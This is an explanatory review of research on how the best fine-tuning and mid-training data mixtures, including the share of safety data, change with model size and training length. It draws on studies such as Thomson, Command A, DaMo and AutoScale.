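*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture search that used two model sizes. The team, mostly at Thomson Reuters, wanted to build a general assistant with particular strengths in law, tax and journalism. They started from open Qwen models with 35 and 397 billion parameters. In the first of two DPO stages, they had to decide how much to train on each of several collections of preference pairs.

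Every trial was expensive, because they had to train a model, generate its answers to a wide range of tasks and have other models grade them. They adapted ADMIRE-BayesOpt, the Bayesian search method that its developers had tested on the Tülu 3 datasets, and ran it in three phases:

1. They trained the small model on a varied set of mixtures, drawn at random around one they had chosen by hand.
2. They let the search pick each new batch of trials, including which of the two models to train, by weighing what a trial might reveal against its cost.
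3. They spent the remaining trials on the large model alone.

The search can use evidence from one size to predict scores at another because its Gaussian process covers both the mixture and the model size. In a simple process of this kind, the correlation between two trials is a product:

$$K\big((w,m),(w',m')\big)=K_{\text{mix}}(w,w')\;\rho(m,m')$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are the mixtures, $m$ and $m'$ are the model sizes, and $K_{\text{mix}}$ is the similarity between mixtures. The number $\rho$ measures how closely scores at the two sizes move together. It is 1 when the sizes are the same, and otherwise the process estimates it from the trials.

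Suppose that scores at each size have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that measurements contain no noise, and that $\rho$ is 0.8. If the small model scores 1 on some mixture, the large model's predicted score on it is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. For a neighbouring mixture with a similarity of 0.78, the prediction is 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.78. If $\rho$ is only 0.3, the prediction for the first mixture is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.95. The small-model trial then barely helps, and there is more reason to run trials on the large model.

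In the Thomson search, the small model's best mixture would have performed worse on the large model than the mixture Chen and colleagues had made by hand. Further search on the large model produced a mixture that scored 0.70 on their target measure, compared with 0.20 for the hand-made one.

This is strong evidence against relying on a single best mixture for all sizes. The small trials were still useful, because they guided the search towards promising mixtures with little compute. The result also doesn't show whether the mixtures ranked in a similar order overall on the two models, because the small model's best mixture could fail on the large model even if most of the ranking held.

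The rise from 0.20 to 0.70 is also hard to interpret. The target measure is a geometric mean of standardised task scores, shifted upwards to keep them positive, and a single very low score can pull it close to zero. For example, if three of four tasks scored 0.8, raising the fourth from 0.003 to 0.5 would lift the mean from 0.20 to 0.71. However, the new mixture also had the highest arithmetic mean over all the validation tasks, including some that the search had not used, so the formula alone does not explain the gain.

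Chen and colleagues report how training on the selected mixture changed the model's skills compared with the same model before this stage of DPO, not compared with a model trained on the hand-made mixture.

| Skill | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Multilingual tasks | +9.1% |
| Summarisation in the target fields | +5.6% |
| General reasoning | +5.1% |
| Reasoning in the target fields | +4.7% |
| Safety and values | +4.5% |
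| Coding | −2.9% |
| Writing | −3.3% |

The model lost some coding and writing ability even though the mixture was chosen to avoid leaving any task far behind. The gain in safety and values is reported as a single number, so it could come from fewer harmful answers, fewer needless refusals, or more politically neutral answers.

### What Cohere saw at 8 and 111 billion parameters

The report *Command A* (2025) describes how the AI company Cohere carried out safety training on a model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere split the data into examples that teach the model to refuse and examples that teach it to answer, to adjust the two separately. The second group included requests for information about sensitive subjects and harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

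At both 8 and 111 billion parameters, they found that instruction tuning was the more efficient way to make a model safe, while preference tuning was crucial for limiting over-refusal. For the safety specialist, they therefore combined an instruction-tuning loss on safety data with an equally weighted preference loss on helpfulness pairs. The main difference was that larger models overfitted more easily, which changed the effect of regularisation.

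This is useful evidence about which stage should teach which behaviour, but not about how much of each kind of data to use, because *Command A* does not compare mixtures across the two sizes. Cohere also merged the safety specialist with models trained for other skills, then trained the merged model further. Cohere says this last round did the most to make the model both safe and helpful, so the specialist's data mixture only partly determined how the finished model behaved.

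The overfitting also suggests that larger models are not always less sensitive to their data. A large model may separate harmful from harmless requests more easily but also memorise a small safety dataset sooner. Repeating such a dataset to raise its weight in the mixture could therefore do more damage to a model with 111 billion parameters than to one with 8 billion.

### A predictor moved between phone assistants

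Other kinds of fine-tuning provide more evidence. In *DaMo* (2025), Shi, Yang and colleagues at the phone maker OPPO studied models that operate a phone by reading its screen and calling its functions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 250 random mixtures of 12 datasets and tested it at four points in each run. They then fitted a small neural network to predict scores on ten tasks from the mixture and the number of training steps. In cross-validation, the network explained 81% of the variation in scores.

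They next applied the predictor to models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was generally above 0.75. They then fitted a linear correction using 20 calibration runs on the new model, which raised the correlation above 0.9. Rescaling one overall prediction cannot change a correlation, so the correction must have combined the predictions for separate tasks differently. The new models therefore differed in how they responded on particular tasks, as well as in their overall scores.

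The table gives average scores after training on four mixtures.

| Model | Equal shares | Shares by dataset size | Predicted best, no calibration | Predicted best, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 65.15 | 64.82 | 68.02 | 68.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.48 | 65.99 | 67.79 | 69.09 |
| InternVL3 14B | 63.56 | 67.80 | 68.86 | 69.75 |

On the 7B model, the uncalibrated mixture did worse than giving every dataset the same share, despite the high correlation. This can happen because scores on a small model can reliably separate bad mixtures from good ones but don't help much in choosing among the good ones. Suppose the scores on the two models follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.75. If one mixture beats another by two standard deviations on the small model, it has about a 95% chance of winning on the 7B model. If it wins by only 0.3 standard deviations, as the best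 few mixtures might, that chance is about 60%.

For every model, calibration improved the result and made the predicted mixture the best of the four. The gains were modest, between 0.6 and 1.3 points, but calibration used only 20 runs, compared with the original 250.

The larger models did not appear less sensitive to the mixture. The gap between the best and worst mixtures in the table was 3.8 points at 3 billion parameters, 3.1 at 7 billion and 6.2 at 14 billion. Two of the models come from one family and the third from another, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Still, fine-tuning on equal shares lowered the 14B model's score from 67.84 to 63.56, so a bad mixture can harm a larger model.

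### Mid-training mixtures at larger sizes

Two studies concern mid-training, the stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, in which developers use selected data to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to test mixtures at a single model size that takes little compute. They trained a specialist model on each type of data, merged the specialists with different weights, and used the best merging weights as mixture weights. To check the method, they fully trained models on 12 mixtures and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between these models' results and those of the merged models.

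They then used the mixture they found with an 8-billion-parameter model to train a 16-billion-parameter model. This mixture outperformed the one their data team had tuned by hand. The result is limited evidence that a mixture carries over to other model sizes, because both models use the same number of parameters, 1.4 billion, for each token. The researchers also compared the carried-over mixture with only one alternative, so a search on the 16B model might have found a better one.

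Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, covered a much wider range. Their law treats a model as having limited capacity that training divides among different kinds of content. It predicts validation loss from the mixture $w$ and the model size $M$ together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w,M)=C+\sum_i\frac{K_i}{\langle t_i,w\rangle^{\alpha_i}\,M^{\beta_i}}$$

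- $\langle t_i,w\rangle$ is the share of the whole mixture made up of content of kind $i$. One dataset can contain several kinds.
- $\alpha_i$ sets how much a larger share of that content helps, and $\beta_i$ sets how much a larger model helps.
- $K_i$ sets the scale of each term, and $C$ is the part of the loss that neither removes.

If every $\beta_i$ were the same, a larger model would shrink all the terms by the same factor and the best mixture would not change. Different exponents make it move. Suppose there are two datasets, each with one kind of content, and that $K_1=K_2$ and $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=1$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

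$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}=M^{(\beta_2-\beta_1)/2}$$

Suppose $\beta_1$ is 0.2, $\beta_2$ is 0.4, and $M$ is measured in units of the small model's size. The best split is even for the small model, but for a model 100 times as large, the best ratio of the first dataset to the second is $100^{0.1}$, or about 1.58, which gives the first dataset 61%. The best mixture therefore changes with model size, and trials at several small sizes can show which dataset's share should grow.

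Li and colleagues fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a mixture for one with 55 billion. As models grew, the best share of knowledge-rich text rose, while the best shares of mathematics and code fell. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models absorb general knowledge more efficiently. This is consistent with earlier work showing that a small model may learn almost nothing from a fact-filled dataset until its share of the mixture passes a threshold.

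They trained the 55-billion-parameter model on several mixtures and compared its weighted average score on seven benchmarks. The hand-designed mixture scored 49.6%, a mixture optimised on small models and carried over unchanged scored 51.4%, and the mixture from the new law scored 53.2%. The carried-over mixture therefore achieved half of the new law's gain over the hand-designed one. Most of that improvement came from one coding test, HumanEval, on which the score rose from 35.4% to 45.0%. The carried-over mixture did slightly worse than the hand-designed one on three of the seven benchmarks.

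The small models' mixture beat the hand-made one here but lost to it in the Thomson search. The quality of the hand-made mixtures may explain this difference as much as how well results transfer, and a developer who already has a carefully tuned mixture has more to lose by replacing it. The law may also be unreliable for safety data, because its derivation assumes that the balance of content changes only slightly between mixtures, and developers may want to compare 5% safety data with 50%.

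### Longer training can change the best mixture

Developers usually train large models on more data than small ones, so a change in the best mixture that looks like an effect of size may be an effect of training length. In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of training length by keeping the model fixed. They pretrained GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, on 0.3 billion and on 1.2 billion tokens, and optimised a mixture for each length. Each mixture beat the other at the length it was optimised for.

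RegMix relies on the ranking of mixtures staying stable between its tiny trial models and the target model, and in its standard experiment the resulting mixture beat weights chosen by hand. Kang and colleagues compared RegMix's mixture with mixtures they had optimised for each training length, and RegMix's fell further behind in the longer run. These results are compatible, because the ranking can be stable enough for a mixture selected with small models to beat a hand-made one, even if a different mixture is best for the longer run.

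Kang and colleagues also derive how the shares should change. Suppose that $N_i$ tokens from dataset $i$ leave a loss of $\beta_iN_i^{-\gamma_i}$, where a larger $\gamma_i$ means that the data runs out of useful effect sooner. (This $\beta_i$ only sets the scale of the loss and is unrelated to the exponent above.) At the best mixture, one more token must reduce the loss equally whichever dataset it comes from, so for some number $\lambda$

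$$\beta_i\gamma_iN_i^{-\gamma_i-1}=\lambda\quad\text{for every }i$$

As the budget grows, $\lambda$ falls. If it falls by a factor of $c$, each $N_i$ grows by a factor of $c^{1/(1+\gamma_i)}$, which is larger for datasets with a smaller $\gamma_i$.

For example, two datasets might have $\gamma$ of 0.2 and 0.8, with 100 million tokens of each in the best mixture for a short run. With $c=16$, the amounts grow to about 1,008 and 467 million, so the first dataset's share rises from 50% to 68%. Applying the same growth factors again gives about 10,160 and 2,180 million tokens, which raises the share to 82%. AutoScale extrapolates this way, by finding the best mixtures for two budgets small enough to search directly and projecting the trend to a larger one.

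The argument probably applies to safety data, though Kang and colleagues did not test any. In the instruction-tuning experiments, direct harmful requests were no longer much of a problem after a few hundred to a thousand safety examples, so further examples seem to add little. The best share of safety data should therefore fall as the total amount of training data grows. A 3% share of a set the size of Tülu 3's would be about 28,000 examples, far more than those experiments needed. When moving from a short run to a long one, it may be safest to keep the number of good safety examples the same rather than their percentage.

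Short trials on the target model, as in Data Mixing Optimization, avoid the problem of model size, but the best mixture can still depend on training length, though it doesn't always. Wang and colleagues repeated their search halfway through a mid-training run of 200 billion tokens, and the new mixture was so similar to the first that switching to it made almost no difference. Their model had already trained on 2 trillion tokens before the run began, whereas Kang and colleagues started from scratch, when a model has the most to learn from every source.

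Increasing model size and training longer may require opposite changes to the mixture. In the AutoScale experiments, Wikipedia and scientific papers helped most in short runs, while varied web text became relatively more valuable in long ones. Under the capacity-aware law, the best share of knowledge-rich data rises with model size. If both increase at once, neither result alone is enough to predict which way the shares should move.

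### Other differences that come with size

The base model usually changes along with the size. The Thomson search compared a Qwen3.6 model with a Qwen3.5 model, so a difference between generations could explain part of the failed transfer. Even models of about the same size can respond very differently to the same mixture, as Xu and colleagues' three models did to the same share of "I don't know" answers.

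Models also differ in the alignment training they have already had. Before the project's training began, the large Qwen model scored 51.5 on Thomson's test of political neutrality and the small one scored 78.5. On a test of robustness, the large model scored 66.7 and the small one 48.7. Because the large model was weaker on neutrality and the small one on robustness, they could well have needed different mixtures even if size made no difference. Meta's comparison is more convincing on this point because Llama 3's 8B and 70B models belong to the same family.

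Training settings are another possible confound. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets from real products. They mostly used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The best learning rate was about the same at every size, but at three times that rate, the larger models became unstable first. Someone comparing mixtures at the higher rate could mistake this instability for an effect of the data. They also found that models began to overfit after about two passes through the data and became worse at following general instructions. A mixture that repeats a small dataset many times may cause the same problems in models of any size.

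O'Neill and colleagues found that tripling the number of examples always lowered the loss for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and that the size of the drop depended mostly on the dataset rather than on the model's size. If extra examples from each dataset help about as much at every model size, the best mixture should change little within that range. But they trained on one dataset at a time and measured loss, so they could not observe datasets competing or an increase in over-refusal.

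The choice of test can make large models look less sensitive to the mixture than they are. Suppose a small model's safety rate varies from 70% to 90% across mixtures and a large model's from 97% to 99%. The large model's range is a tenth as wide, but in both models the worst mixture produces three times as many unsafe answers as the best. Harder test prompts might reveal a much wider spread in the large model.

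### What a developer can carry over

Large differences between mixtures are the most likely to hold at another size. If a dataset makes a small model clearly less safe because its "safe" answers contain harmful advice, there is little reason to expect a larger model to benefit from it. Small models are therefore useful for rejecting datasets, removing bad examples and ruling out extreme proportions. In Cohere's experience, the roles of the training stages also seem to carry over. Instruction tuning does more to teach refusal, while preference tuning does more to prevent over-refusal.

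An exact share of safety data is much less likely to carry over. Meta's result suggests trying less safety data when moving to a larger model of the same family and more when moving to a smaller one. The adjustment has to be checked with tests of both harm and over-refusal, since too much safety data would look like an improvement if only harm were tested, and too little would if only over-refusal were tested. If the length of training also changes, it makes sense to compare a mixture with the same share of safety data to one with the same number of safety examples.

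Testing several of the small model's best mixtures on the target model is also better than testing only the winner. A developer might test the top five, along with the current hand-made mixture and an even split. This would have kept the Thomson developers from adopting the mixture that scored best on the small model, and Shi and colleagues from using a predicted mixture that did worse than an even split. A developer with enough compute for about 20 runs on the target model can use them to recalibrate the small model's predictions, as Shi and colleagues did.

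When even a few full runs are too expensive, trials at two or more smaller sizes can show whether the best mixture changes with model size. Li and colleagues compared several ways of dividing a fixed budget among model sizes, and their predictions were most accurate when they concentrated the trials on the smallest and largest models the budget allowed. If the best share of safety data is the same at both ends of that range, using it for a somewhat larger model is a reasonable risk. If it falls from 30% to 20%, it will probably fall further, so it makes sense to test a lower share before the full run.
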